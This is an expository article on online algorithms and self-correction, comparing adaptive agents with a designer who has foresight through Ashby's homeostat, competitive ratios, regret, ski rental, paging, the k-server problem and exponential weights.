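# Measuring AI self-correction against a designer who foresaw every failure

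## What does it mean to correct failures as well as a designer who foresaw them?

A system corrects itself when it repairs its own failures while running. The alternative is for a designer to work out in advance what will go wrong and build in the responses. Machines and programs that must work for a long time in a world their makers cannot fully predict, including AI agents and aircraft controls, need some of both. One way to judge self-correction is to compare how well the system does with how well it would have done if its designer had known every failure beforehand. Computer scientists made that comparison exact in the 1980s, and learning theorists and control engineers have since developed their own versions.

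### The homeostat

The comparison is older than the mathematics. *Design for a Brain* (1952), by the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, compares an automatic pilot with the homeostat, a machine Ashby had built. The automatic pilot keeps an aeroplane level by moving the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings, against any roll. If a mechanic connects the ailerons properly, it copes with turbulent air indefinitely. If he connects them in reverse, it makes a small roll worse and "would persist in its wrong action to the very end". The homeostat, connected in reverse, would also begin by making the roll worse, but only until the deviation grew large enough to trigger a change in its own settings.

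Unlike the aeroplane, which was a thought experiment, the homeostat was a real device. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends out a current proportional to its magnet's distance from the central position, and the currents from the other three units move that magnet. Each current passes through one component that sets its direction and another that sets its strength. Depending on these settings, a push on one magnet either ends with all four back at the centre or makes them drive one another outwards, faster and faster.

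So far this is an ordinary feedback machine that works well or badly depending on its wiring. Ashby added a stepping switch to each unit, with 25 positions that set different values for direction and strength, taken from a table of random numbers. When a magnet swings out to about 45 degrees, a relay closes and the switch moves one position, then moves again every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back. The four switches give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations, and nothing in the machine selects promising ones. Unstable settings drive a magnet far enough to close the relay, so the switches keep moving until they reach a stable setting. Ashby called this property ultrastability. His 1960 wording, reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System*, describes a fast feedback between the machine and its environment and a much slower, intermittent one that changes how the machine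 reacts.

It worked, at least on a small scale. Ashby ran a single unit and reversed its connection by hand, and the first new setting happened to restore stability. When he reversed it again, three settings failed before the fourth held. He also tested the finished machine with what he called "unusual" complications, which nobody had thought of until the machine was built. In one, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together. The machine became unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached a new stable setting. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again because the new setting depended on the fibre.

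Ashby recognized that such a search can take too long to be useful, writing that "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure". If one setting in ten suits any given environment, and the chances are independent, only one in 10ᴺ suits N environments at once. A search that takes a second for one environment would then take about a minute and a half for three and 3.2 billion centuries for twenty. He devoted the later chapters to systems of loosely joined parts, which can settle much faster because the parts can settle one after another.

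Ashby never compared the harm done during the search with the harm done by an automatic pilot whose ailerons were connected correctly from the start. If the machine takes one step every two or three seconds and repairs itself on the fourth trial, the aeroplane is under the wrong controls for about ten seconds. Ashby passed over this because the search is short and the settled state long, so the transient settings become negligible over a long enough life. That is right if disturbances stop or come ever more rarely, but if a new one arrives every minute, searching takes up the same share of the machine's life however long it runs.

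*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) describes the gap by distinguishing regulation by error from regulation by cause. A centre in a cow's brain raises heat production only after the blood cools, which is regulation by error. Ordinarily, the skin senses cold air and heat production rises before the blood cools, which is regulation by cause. Conant and Ashby argue that regulation by error always leaves some variation in the outcome, while regulation by cause can in principle leave none. By this argument regulation by cause is better, but measuring how much better requires units.

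### Costs and three designers

An agent acts in a series of rounds, numbered 1 to T. In any round a disturbance may occur, meaning something in the environment or in the agent's own machinery that makes its present behaviour fail. The agent acts and incurs a loss for the round, in the simplest case 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A run is the sequence of disturbances over all T rounds, and the agent's loss on the run is the sum of its losses in each round. A design, or policy, is a rule for what to do in each situation the agent may meet. A self-correcting agent in effect revises its design as it goes, knowing only what has happened so far.

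The comparator is an imagined designer who faces the same run. It is purely a yardstick; as *Optimistic Learning for Communication Networks* (2025) points out, the algorithm neither contains it nor needs it in order to run. Three such designers recur in the literature, and all of them know the whole sequence of disturbances in advance:

- The full-foresight designer picks the cheapest actions for that sequence, round by round. Computer scientists call the resulting cost the offline optimum.
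- The fixed-design designer must install one design and keep it throughout.
- The limited-change designer may change the design at most S times.

If S is zero, the limited-change designer is the same as the fixed-design one, and raising S can only lower the designer's total loss. *Explore no more* (2015) uses this comparator, the sequence of actions with the lowest total loss among those with at most S switches. The idea comes from 1998 work by Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth. The reason for allowing switches, as *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) explains, is that a single fixed choice is a poor standard when the best choice keeps changing.

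A design is a rule for choosing actions, not a single action, so how much "one design" restricts the designer depends on which rules are allowed. *Best of Both Worlds in Online Control* (Goel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) uses as its comparator the policy in a stated class that performs best on the given disturbances. If the class is small, such as all rules that respond in simple proportion to the current state, the comparator may be easy to match. If it includes every possible sequence of actions, the best policy in the class is the full-foresight designer. A claim that an agent does "as well as the best fixed design" therefore means little unless the reader knows the class.

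There are two ways to express the gap. One is a ratio. An agent is c-competitive if, on every sequence,

agent's cost ≤ c × full-foresight designer's cost + b,

where b is a constant that does not depend on the sequence. The smallest c for which this holds is the competitive ratio. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, trace the measure to Sleator and Tarjan (1985), in *Amortized Efficiency of List Update and Paging Rules*. Sleator and Tarjan considered a list in which reaching the item in place i costs i, and a rule that moves each item to the front after use. Jon Bentley and Catherine McGeoch had already shown that this rule costs at most twice as much as the best list that never changes. Sleator and Tarjan proved the factor of 2 against any rule at all, including rules that know every future request. This is a much stronger result,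 because the best unchanging list can itself be worse than full foresight by more than any constant factor.

The other way to compare the agent with a designer is to subtract the designer's total loss from the agent's. This difference is called regret. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average excess loss per round approaches zero. For example, a regret of √T is 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. Any of the three designers can serve as the comparator. In his foreword to Francesco Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi counts this freedom of choice among the ways online learning differs from ordinary statistical learning.

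Goel and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two measures. Sublinear regret means that the agent's average cost eventually matches the comparator's, whereas even the best competitive ratio guarantees only that the agent's cost stays within a constant multiple of the comparator's. But the competitive ratio compares the agent with the unrestricted optimum, while regret usually compares it with the best policy in a limited class.

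No agent can guarantee sublinear regret against a designer with full foresight. Suppose there are two possible responses and a fair coin decides which one works in each of T rounds. Every agent fails in half the rounds on average, while a designer who knows how the coin will fall never fails, so the expected regret is T/2 whatever the agent does. In *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) study the cases in between by letting the comparator move and measuring the total distance P that its decisions travel. The best achievable regret in their setting grows like √(T(1 + P)), which is sublinear for a comparator that moves little and linear for one that moves by a fixed amount every round.

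### Eight rounds

A small example shows how much the choice of comparator matters. An agent chooses between two responses, A and B, in each of eight rounds. The responses that work are A, A, A, A, B, B, A and B, in that order. The agent starts with A and then repeats whatever would have worked in the previous round.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
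| Response that works | A | A | A | A | B | B | A | B | |
| Agent | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | A | 3 |
| Best fixed design | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | 3 |
| Best design with one change | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | 1 |
| Full foresight | A | A | A | A | B | B | A | B | 0 |

The agent's behaviour is the same in every case, but its regret depends on which designer it is compared with. Its regret is zero against the best fixed design, and one could report that the lack of foresight did no harm. If the designer can make one change, after round 4, the regret is 2 and the ratio is 3. Against full foresight, the regret is 3 and the ratio is undefined, because it would be 3 divided by 0.

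Even with the constant b, this agent has no finite ratio. The full-foresight designer never fails in this game, so the agent's failures would have to stay below b however long the run lasted. But on the sequence B A B A and so on, the agent fails every time, so its failures eventually exceed any fixed b.

The usual remedy is to count changes as well as failures, as Zhang and colleagues do in their definition of the ratio. Here each change of response adds 1 to the total, as each failure does. The agent changes twice, before rounds 6 and 8, and its total is 5. The full-foresight designer now does best by changing once and accepting the failure in round 7, for a total of 2. The ratio on this run is 2.5.

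Penalising switches as well as failures also lets us prove a bound for every run. If the working response changes k times, the agent fails at most k + 1 times and switches at most k + 1 times, so its total penalty is at most 2k + 2. Across two neighbouring rounds with different working responses, any sequence of actions, even the designer's, must include a switch or a failure. If we count only every second such pair, so that no round appears twice, the designer's penalty is at least k/2. The agent's penalty is therefore at most 4 times the designer's, plus 2. On the alternating sequence the ratio approaches 4, so the bound is tight. But a bounded ratio does not guarantee low regret. On that same sequence the agent's penalty is almost 2 per round, compared with one half for a design that always plays A, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

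### The worst case and the adversary

The eight rounds are only one sequence, and the agent could look better or much worse on another, so the guarantees cover all sequences. Ben-David and colleagues describe this approach as pessimistic. Its advantage is that it requires no assumptions about which sequences are likely, because a bound that holds on every sequence also holds under any unknown distribution. Its disadvantage is that an agent that would do well in practice can be rated poorly because of a few contrived sequences.

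Theorists model the source of the disturbances as an adversary. An oblivious adversary knows the agent's rule but fixes the whole sequence of disturbances in advance. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) defines an adaptive adversary as one that may let each round's losses depend on the agent's past actions. The two types are equivalent for an agent that never randomises, since even an oblivious adversary can predict its every move.

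An agent that randomises can do much worse against an adversary that reacts to its actions than against a sequence fixed in advance. Suppose an agent flips a coin once, at the start, to choose between A and B, and then plays that response in every round. Against any fixed sequence, it fails in half the rounds on average. An adaptive adversary watches the first action and makes only the other response work from round 2 onwards, so the agent fails in every remaining round. Ben-David and colleagues proved that when an adaptive adversary's own cost is the full-foresight optimum for the resulting sequence, some deterministic agent can match any competitive guarantee that a randomised agent has.

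The comparison is also harder to interpret when the adversary reacts to the agent. The opposite design would have failed at most once on the sequence that the one-coin agent provoked. But if a designer had installed the opposite design, the adversary would have targeted that design instead. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) observes that regret has a simple meaning only when the adversary is oblivious, meaning that it doesn't react to the agent's actions. Policy regret fixes this problem by counting the failures that the comparator's own design would have provoked.

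### Four assumptions

The eight-round game gives the agent advantages that real systems often do not, and much of the theory consists of removing them. First, the agent knows the system. A and B are the only responses, and after each round the agent learns which of them would have worked. The homeostat's switches received no information except that the present setting had failed, so they stepped blindly.

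The agent's corrections also don't affect later disturbances, since the sequence is A A A A B B A B whatever the agent plays. Ashby's glass fibre example, however, shows that a correction can create a later disturbance. The machine repaired itself by settling on a setting that relied on the fibre, so removing the fibre then became a disturbance.

The measure also assumes that failures can be undone. Each counts as 1, and the next round starts afresh. Ashby imagined a homeostat wired to a relay that would release a powerful spring when the magnets reached some arbitrary position, dragging them away from the centre. The machine would do nothing to avoid that position, and he conceded that its method is "essentially useless" in an environment with such lethal jumps.

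Finally, failures are visible. Ashby noted that animals spit out strychnine because it is intensely bitter, but have no defence against a poison without taste or smell. He also cited a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Several times, her mother had smelt burning flesh and found her leaning unconcernedly against the hot stove.

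## Within what factor of the designer's cost can an agent stay?

### Patch or redesign

An agent has one fault that keeps coming back. Each time, it can patch the fault with 1 unit of work, which fixes only that occurrence, or redesign the faulty part with B units, after which the fault needs no more work. The agent doesn't know how many times the fault will return. Computer scientists call this problem ski rental, or rent-or-buy, because they usually describe it with a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for B, without knowing how many days the snow will last.

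If the fault occurs g times in all, the full-foresight designer's cost is g or B, whichever is smaller. Borodin and Pankratov (2019) show in *Online Algorithms* that an agent can stay within a factor of two of that cost by patching the first B − 1 occurrences and redesigning at the next. If the fault stops before the redesign, the agent's cost equals the designer's. Otherwise the agent's cost is B − 1 for patches plus B for the redesign, while the designer's is B, so the ratio is at most 2 − 1/B. For B = 10, the worst case is 19 against 10.

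Singla (2022) proves in *Lecture 6* that no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 2 − 1/B. Every such rule sets a number m of patches that the agent will make before it redesigns. In the worst case, the fault stops just after the redesign, having occurred m + 1 times. The agent's cost is then m + B, and the designer's is the smaller of m + 1 and B. If m + 1 is at most B, the ratio is 1 + (B − 1)/(m + 1), which falls as m grows and reaches 2 − 1/B when m = B − 1. If m is B or more, the ratio is 1 + m/B, which is at least 2. With B = 10, the worst-case costs for the agent and designer are 10 and 1 if the agent redesigns at once, 14 and 5 if it redesigns after four patches, and 24 and 10 if it redesigns after fourteen. If the agent never redesigns, the ratio has no upper bound.

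The definition of the competitive ratio includes an additive constant, and a single fault costs this agent at most 2B − 1, so a large enough constant would cover the entire cost. The bound applies when the constant is zero, or when a run contains many separate faults and the adversary repeats the trick with each.

The adversary in this proof has to know when the agent will redesign. The agent can prevent this by choosing the moment at random, provided the adversary is oblivious and cannot watch. In Singla's simplest example, the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to patch B − 1 times or only 3B/4 times before redesigning. If the fault stops just after the earlier redesign, that redesign is wasted only half the time, because in the other half the agent is still patching. The agent's expected cost is never more than 15/8 times the designer's.

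Borodin and Pankratov use a linear program to derive a better distribution. The agent redesigns after i patches, for i from 0 to B − 1, with a probability proportional to (1 − 1/B)^(B−1−i), so later redesigns are more likely. For B = 10, it redesigns at the first occurrence about 6% of the time and after nine patches about 15% of the time. These weights make the expected ratio the same whenever the fault stops, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing the moment. The ratio is 1/(1 − (1 − 1/B)^B), which is about 1.54 for B = 10 and approaches e/(e − 1), about 1.58, as B grows. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech prove that no randomised rule can achieve a lower ratio. However, an adaptive adversary can wait until it sees the redesign and then stop the fault, which raises the ratio back to 2 − 1/B.

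So with a single yes-or-no redesign, an agent without foresight incurs less than twice the designer's cost, however much the redesign costs. The factor is larger when there are more options. *Rent, Lease or Buy* (2008) describes results by Damaschke for an agent with a series of possible redesigns, each costing more to install than the last but less to live with, where the agent bears the full installation cost of every one it installs. The best ratio a deterministic rule can achieve is then between about 3.62 and 4, and a randomised rule achieves about 2.9.

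### Limited room

In rent-or-buy, the agent makes one decision and never has reason to reverse it. Often, though, an agent can keep only some of its fixes ready and must put one away to make room for another. The standard model of this is paging. A computer's fast memory, or cache, holds k pages of data. Requesting a page that is in the cache costs nothing. If the page is missing, the computer fetches it at a cost of 1 and evicts another page to make room. For an agent, the pages are fixes, and a miss is a fault whose fix it has put away.

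Two common rules are first in, first out (FIFO), which evicts the page that has been in the cache longest, and least recently used (LRU), which evicts the page that has gone unused longest. Both have a competitive ratio of k. To show that the ratio is at most k, we can divide the run into blocks, each as long as possible while containing only k different pages. Either rule misses at most k times in a block. The designer must miss at least once from the start of a block through the first request of the next, because those requests are for k + 1 different pages and the cache holds only k.

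Borodin and Pankratov also show that no deterministic rule has a ratio below k, the number of pages the cache holds. The adversary uses only k + 1 pages and always requests the one the agent has just evicted, so the agent misses every time. On a miss, the designer evicts the page whose next request lies furthest in the future. The other k − 1 pages in the cache must all be requested before that one is, so the designer misses at most once in k requests. For example, if the cache holds three pages and the requests repeat 1, 2, 3, 4, an agent using LRU evicts each page just before it is needed. Once the cache is full, the agent misses every time, while the designer misses every third time.

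### Any number of configurations

Every page costs the same to fetch, but in a more general model, the metrical task system, both changes and failures can vary in cost. The agent is in one of n states, which can stand for n designs, and the cost of moving between two states is the distance between them. Each disturbance is a list of the costs of handling it in each state. The agent sees the list, can move to another state, and then incurs the cost listed for the state it is in. This is a little easier for the agent than the eight-round game, in which it had to respond before it knew what would work.

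The best ratio a deterministic agent can guarantee with n states is exactly 2n − 1, whatever the distances between them. *The Randomized k-Server Conjecture is False!* (Bubeck, Coester and Rabani, 2023) credits this result to the 1987 work that introduced these systems. With two states the ratio is 3, compared with less than 2 for rent-or-buy, because here the adversary can penalize the new design as well as the old one.

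To see why 2n − 1 is a lower bound on this factor, suppose an adversary always puts a tiny cost on the agent's current state and none on the others. The agent must then either keep incurring that cost or keep moving. Now imagine 2n − 1 designers, one in the agent's state and two in each other state. When the agent stays, it and the one designer in its state both incur the tiny cost. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, one of the two designers in s′ moves to s, covering the same distance, which again leaves one designer in the agent's state and two in each other state. The designers' combined cost is therefore about the same as the agent's, apart from their starting costs and some tiny extras. The designer with the lowest cost incurs at most about 1/(2n − 1) of the agent's cost, and a full-foresight designer does at least as well.

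This result is discouraging for an agent with many designs to choose from, because with a thousand states the guarantee is only a factor of 1,999. To do better, the agent needs some structure in its states. The best-studied problem with such structure is the k-server problem.

### The k-server problem

Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Refute a Widespread Belief About Online Algorithms* uses a firm with k plumbers to explain the problem. Calls come in one at a time from different places, and the firm must send a plumber to each before it knows where the next call will be. It tries to minimize the total distance the plumbers travel. The places form a metric space, which means only that distances are symmetric and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Paging is the special case in which all distances are equal and the cached pages are the places where the plumbers are standing.

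Always sending the nearest plumber can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose there are two plumbers, one at each end of a long street, and every call comes from one of two neighbouring houses at the west end. The western plumber walks back and forth between them forever while the other stands idle. A designer would have brought the second plumber over at the start.

Manasse, McGeoch and Sleator introduced the problem in 1988 and proved that no deterministic rule has a ratio below k in any space with more than k points. The proof can again use imaginary designers. On k + 1 points, the agent always leaves exactly one uncovered, and the adversary always requests that one. Each of k designers leaves a different one of the other points uncovered. When the agent moves a server from x to the requested point r, the one designer with no server at x moves a server from r to x. Together, the k designers move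 their servers as far as the agent does, so at least one of them moves servers at most 1/k as far.

Manasse and colleagues conjectured that some deterministic rule achieves a ratio of k with k servers in every metric space. The problem is also a metrical task system, with each placement of the servers as a state, but the general bound for such systems is much looser. Three servers among twenty points have 1,140 possible placements, which gives a general bound of 2,279, compared with a conjectured ratio of 3.

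### The work function algorithm

The rule that most researchers expected to achieve k depends on a calculation that needs no foresight. After t requests, the agent can work out the least that a designer could have spent so far in order to serve all t of them and end up with the servers in a given placement X. This number is the work function, w_t(X). At the start it is just the cost of moving the servers from their initial positions to X. When a request arrives at r, the value stays the same for every placement that includes r. For any other placement, the designer must have had a server at r and then moved it on, so

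w_t(X) = the smallest value, over the points x in X, of w_{t−1}(X with r in place of x) + the distance from r to x.

The lowest value of w_t over all placements is the full-foresight designer's cost up to that point. The work function algorithm moves the agent to a placement X that covers the request and minimizes the sum of w_t(X) and the agent's cost of getting to X. The sum includes the cost of getting there because the placement with the lowest w_t may keep changing, and an agent that always followed it would incur a cost for every move.

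In this example, the two western houses are at positions 0 and 1 on the street, the plumbers start at 0 and 10, and the calls alternate between the two houses, starting with 1. On call t, the algorithm's sum for sending the western plumber is t + 1, because a designer using only that plumber would have travelled t and the agent would travel 1 now. The sum for fetching the eastern plumber is 18, because the designer would have travelled 9 to bring that plumber from 10 to 1 and the agent would travel the same 9 now. The algorithm sends the western plumber until the two sums are equal, on the seventeenth call. If it breaks the tie by fetching the eastern plumber, it has travelled 16 + 9 = 25 in total, and it need not move again as long as the calls keep coming from the same two houses. The designer travels 9. The agent's distance is more than twice that, but the guarantee also allows an additive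 constant, here the initial distance of 10 between the plumbers, so the limit is 2 × 9 + 10 = 28.

In 1995, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that the algorithm's ratio is at most 2k − 1 in any metric space, which left a gap of almost a factor of two. Chrobak and Larmore had already proved a ratio of k for two servers, and over the next decades researchers closed the gap for points on a line and several other special cases. Coester and Koutsoupias (2021), in *Towards the k-server conjecture*, gave a single proof of these cases but wrote that their findings had made them less confident in the conjecture.

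### The proof of September 2026

In *The k-server conjecture is true* (2026), Coester, Koutsoupias and Zbysiński prove that, in every metric space, the work function algorithm moves its k servers a total distance of at most k times the optimum, plus the sum of the distances between their starting points.

The proof begins with an accounting step from Chrobak and Larmore. A request raises the work function by different amounts for different placements, and the largest rise is the request's extended cost. Summed over the run, the extended costs are at least the agent's travel plus the work function's value at the agent's final placement, and that value is at least the optimum. It is therefore enough to prove that the extended costs total at most k + 1 times the optimum plus a constant, since the agent's travel is then at most k times the optimum plus the same constant.

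The proof bounds the sum with a potential, a number computed from the work function after each request. The potential must rise by at least the extended cost each time but never exceed k + 1 times the work function at any placement. Earlier proofs used such potentials for particular spaces, but nobody had found one that worked for every space.

The work function is hard to work with because its formula takes minimums of sums. Coester and colleagues replace each cost a with the power z^a of a formal symbol z. Multiplying two powers adds their exponents, and the lowest exponent in a sum of powers is the minimum, so ordinary algebra can compute minimums of sums. The lowest terms could cancel, so the proof gives the terms independent coefficients to prevent this. Each point gets a column of k entries, and the work function of a placement is the lowest exponent in the determinant of its k columns.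 With two servers at the start, for example, the determinant has two terms, one for each way of assigning the servers to the two destinations, and the lower exponent is the cost of the cheaper assignment. A new request changes the coordinates and replaces one row.

The potential is the lowest exponent in any full-size determinant of a larger matrix. Each column of that matrix is the product of two of the original columns, adjusted for the distance between the two points. If a k × k matrix has determinant D, the matrix formed from its pairwise products has determinant D^(k+1), because each basis vector appears twice in its own square and once in each of the k − 1 mixed products. The factor k + 1 arises because exponents stand for costs, and raising D to the power k + 1 multiplies its exponents by k + 1.

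AI did much of this work. The mathematicians designed the potential and proved the case of three servers without AI. Discussions with two AI models then helped them find a more symmetric version, and a third model, ChatGPT 6 Astra, derived a proof for every k. The mathematicians recast that proof using columns.

The work function algorithm is slow to run, however. According to Huang (2026), in *The Harmonic Online k-Server Algorithm Is Poly(k)-Competitive*, known implementations take time per request that either grows exponentially with k or keeps growing with the number of past requests. Huang studies Harmonic, a much simpler rule that needs no memory and picks a server at random, with probability inversely proportional to its distance from the request. Huang proves that Harmonic's ratio is at most 2k⁴, whereas the best earlier bound was exponential in k. An older result shows that the ratio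 is at least k(k + 1)/2, so with ten servers Harmonic cannot guarantee a ratio better than 55, compared with 10 for the work function algorithm. An agent with little memory or time may have to accept this weaker guarantee.

### Random choices among many configurations

Random choices help far more here than in rent-or-buy. In paging with k + 1 pages, an oblivious adversary does not know which page the agent has evicted. The best it can do is something like requesting pages at random, so the agent misses once in k + 1 requests on average. The designer still evicts the page that will come up last, and does not miss again until every page other than the current one has been requested. That takes an average of (k + 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) requests, because each new page tends to take longer to appear than the one before. The ratio of the agent's misses to the designer's is therefore 1 + 1/2 + …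 + 1/k, which grows like the logarithm of k. For k = 100 it is about 5.2, against 100 for a deterministic agent.

Randomised rules for paging achieve a ratio of order log k, but this is not possible for k servers in every metric space. Bubeck and colleagues constructed spaces of k + 1 points in which every randomised rule has a ratio of at least order log² k, refuting what most researchers had believed for about thirty years.

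With k + 1 points, the servers leave one point uncovered, and we can track this hole instead of the servers. The adversary can move the hole by repeatedly requesting the points where it does not want the hole to be. The construction starts with a ring, on which two equally long paths connect opposite points, and the adversary forces the hole from one of these points to the other. The agent first has to move the hole far enough along one path that switching to the other would save nothing. The adversary then repeatedly tosses a coin to choose a path, and forces the hole one step forward if it is on that path. One path is chosen less often than the other, by roughly the square root of the number of tosses, and the adversary finally forces the hole to finish along this path. A designer would have taken it from the start, but the agent could not know which path it would be. Replacing every link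 of the ring with a smaller copy of the whole construction repeats the problem at every scale. If the ratio of the agent's cost to the designer's is C at one level, the next level adds about √C, so after w levels the ratio is about w². The number of points grows exponentially with w, so this ratio is about log² k.

This bound is tight up to a constant factor, because an unreleased OpenAI model proved that a randomised rule can achieve a ratio of order log² k on every metric space. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the result. For metrical task systems, the best randomised ratio is also of order log² n in the worst spaces, compared with 2n − 1 for the best deterministic rule.

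The benefit of randomising depends on keeping the random choices secret until an adversary can no longer exploit them. Huang points out that k is also the best possible ratio for a randomised agent if the adversary is adaptive, meaning it can respond to the agent's choices. Randomising is therefore a good defence against weather or wear, but a poor one against an attacker who is watching.

### Do these ratios tell good methods from bad ones?

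A standard objection is that worst-case ratios can rank methods wrongly, or not rank them at all. Borodin and Pankratov raise this objection for paging, where LRU and FIFO both have ratio k but LRU is far better in practice. Programs tend to return to pages they used recently, and LRU keeps those pages, while FIFO ignores when a page was last used.

With a two-page cache, LRU and FIFO both have a competitive ratio of 2, but they can perform differently on the same requests. If the requests are 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 and so on, LRU never evicts page 1, so it misses only the new pages, which even the designer must fetch. FIFO repeatedly evicts page 1 because it has been there longest. Once the pattern settles, FIFO misses three requests in every four, while LRU misses two.

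Borodin and Pankratov also object that the ratio k makes larger caches look worse, when they plainly work better. This objection seems weaker than the first, because the designer in the comparison has the same larger cache. A rising ratio means only that foresight is worth more when there is more room to use it, and LRU never misses more often with a larger cache. But somebody who used the ratio to decide how much memory to buy would be badly misled.

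The University of Bonn's lecture notes *Algorithms and Uncertainty* (2020) defend worst-case analysis on the usual ground that a guarantee assuming essentially nothing about the input cannot rest on a wrong assumption.

Another reply is that the ratio sometimes separates methods very well. Singla compares two rules for Sleator and Tarjan's list problem. One keeps the items in order of how often they have been requested, which would suit requests drawn independently from fixed probabilities. In practice it apparently does badly, and its competitive ratio grows in proportion to the length of the list. The other rule moves each item to the front when it is requested, which keeps the ratio at 2. The frequency rule fails because old counts keep an item near the front long after requests for it have stopped, and worst-case analysis reveals that weakness.

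Most later researchers accept the objection and change the model. Albers and colleagues, for example, measure how many different pages occur in any n consecutive requests and use that number to bound precisely how often a paging rule misses. The bound is lower for a program that keeps returning to a few pages. Other researchers draw the requests at random, put a fixed set of them in random order, or give the agent extra resources or predictions. Each of these changes brings back an assumption that can fail. The worst-case ratio is best read as a guarantee, and two methods with the same guarantee can perform very differently.

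### What the price depends on

None of these ratios depends on the length of the run. As long as the model's conditions hold, an agent that repairs itself for ten years stays within the same factor of the designer's cost as one that does so for a day. The cost of a redesign, B, also matters little, since the rent-or-buy ratio stays below 2 for every B.

The ratio depends more on how many configurations the adversary can force the agent to choose between, and on how those configurations are related. The designs in a general task system have nothing in common, and the ratio grows with their number. With servers, moving one leaves the others where they were, so the agent keeps most of its preparation when it corrects part of it, and the ratio is therefore k rather than something in the thousands.

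A small change to the problem can break this relation. In the k-taxi problem, each request names a pick-up point and a destination, and the taxi that answers ends up at the destination. Only the empty driving counts as a cost. *The Online k-Taxi Problem Is Competitive on All Metrics* (Coester, Huang and Poon, 2026) gives a randomised rule for k taxis with a ratio of 9^(k−1) against adaptive adversaries, and cites a lower bound of 2^k − 1. For ten taxis that lower bound is 1,023, while ten servers have a ratio of 10. The only change is that a disturbance can now move part of the agent's preparation somewhere else. With two taxis on a line, a rule that moves only the taxi it sends also needs memory, because no such rule has a finite ratio if it looks only at the present positions.

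A similar problem arises when each server moves in its own space. Each request names one point in every space, and the agent must have at least one server at its named point. *Tight Bounds for Randomized Generalized k-Server on Uniform Metrics* (2026) puts the deterministic ratio at 2^k − 1 or more, even when all distances within a space are equal. Random choices reduce it to order k log k, but if some servers cost more to move than others, even the randomised ratio is exponential in k. An agent with a dozen parts that each need their own adjustment may be unable to stay within a useful factor of the cost achievable with full foresight.

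## Can an agent match the best design chosen in hindsight?

An agent has a much better chance against the fixed-design designer, who must keep one of N designs throughout. The agent can make its excess loss per round relative to this designer shrink towards zero on every possible run.

In each round the agent picks one of the N designs and then learns the loss each design would have had, a number between 0 and 1. For now, changing designs adds no loss, and the agent's choices do not affect later disturbances.

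The agent has to choose at random, because an adversary that can predict each choice can make the chosen design fail and let the others work. A predictable agent would then fail in all T rounds. Only one design fails in each round, so the best of the N designs fails at most T/N times. With 16 designs and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at least 9,375.

### Exponential weights

The standard method is exponential weights, or Hedge. The agent starts by giving each design a weight of 1. After each round, it multiplies each design's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the learning rate η is a small positive number. It then draws its next design with probabilities proportional to the weights, so frequent failures make a design unlikely to be drawn but never rule it out.

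In the eight-round game, where the responses that work are A, A, A, A, B, B, A and B, a suitable η is 0.83. Each failure cuts a response's weight to 43% of what it was. The exponential-weights agent fails 4.0 times on average, while always playing A fails 3 times. The simpler agent, which repeats whatever would have worked last time, also fails 3 times. But when the responses that work alternate B, A, B, A and so on, the simpler agent fails in all eight rounds, while exponential weights fails 4.8 times on average and either fixed response fails 4 times.

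The proof that this works on every run is short. The version here uses an inequality from Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*. Let W_t be the sum of all the weights after t rounds, so that W_0 = N. If the agent picks design i with probability p_i in round t, and that design costs ℓ_i, then

W_t / W_{t−1} = Σ p_i e^(−ηℓ_i) ≤ e^(−η × (agent's expected cost in round t) + η²/8).

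The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, which holds for any costs between 0 and 1. Multiplying over all T rounds gives

W_T ≤ N e^(−ηC + η²T/8),

where C is the agent's expected total cost. But W_T is at least the weight of the best design alone, which is e^(−ηL) if that design costs L in total. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

C − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A small η increases the first term because the agent is slow to find the best design, and a large η increases the second because the agent overreacts to single failures. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms equal, and the regret is then at most √(T ln N / 2).

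For 16 designs and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.047, so each failure lowers a design's weight by about 4.6%. The two terms are about 59 each, so the agent has at most about 118 excess failures, or 0.012 per round. For a million rounds, the bound is about 1,180, or 0.0012 per round. The bound grows slowly with the number of designs, because N appears only inside a logarithm. With a million designs instead of 16, the bound for 10,000 rounds rises from 118 to 263.

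The agent needs to know T to use the formula for η. If it doesn't know T, it can guess a value and start again with double the guess whenever the run lasts longer than guessed, which raises the bound by a constant factor.

The weights also don't have to start equal. *Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies exponential weights to language-model systems that choose among ready-made prompts and sets of model parameters. Its bound replaces ln N with ln(1/p), where p is the share of the initial weight on the design that turns out best. A designer who put half the initial weight on the best of the 16 designs would cut the bound from 118 to 59.

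### How much lower could the bound be?

The guarantee of 118 can't be improved much, because no method could lower it below about 88. Suppose each of the 16 designs has its own fair coin, which decides in every round whether that design works. Any agent then averages 5,000 failures in 10,000 rounds, and so does each design, but the agent is compared with whichever design turns out luckiest. The standard deviation of each design's failures is 50, and the lowest of 16 such totals is on average about 1.77 standard deviations below the mean, or 4,912. The agent's expected regret is therefore about 88, so its regret must be at least that high on at least one sequence of outcomes.

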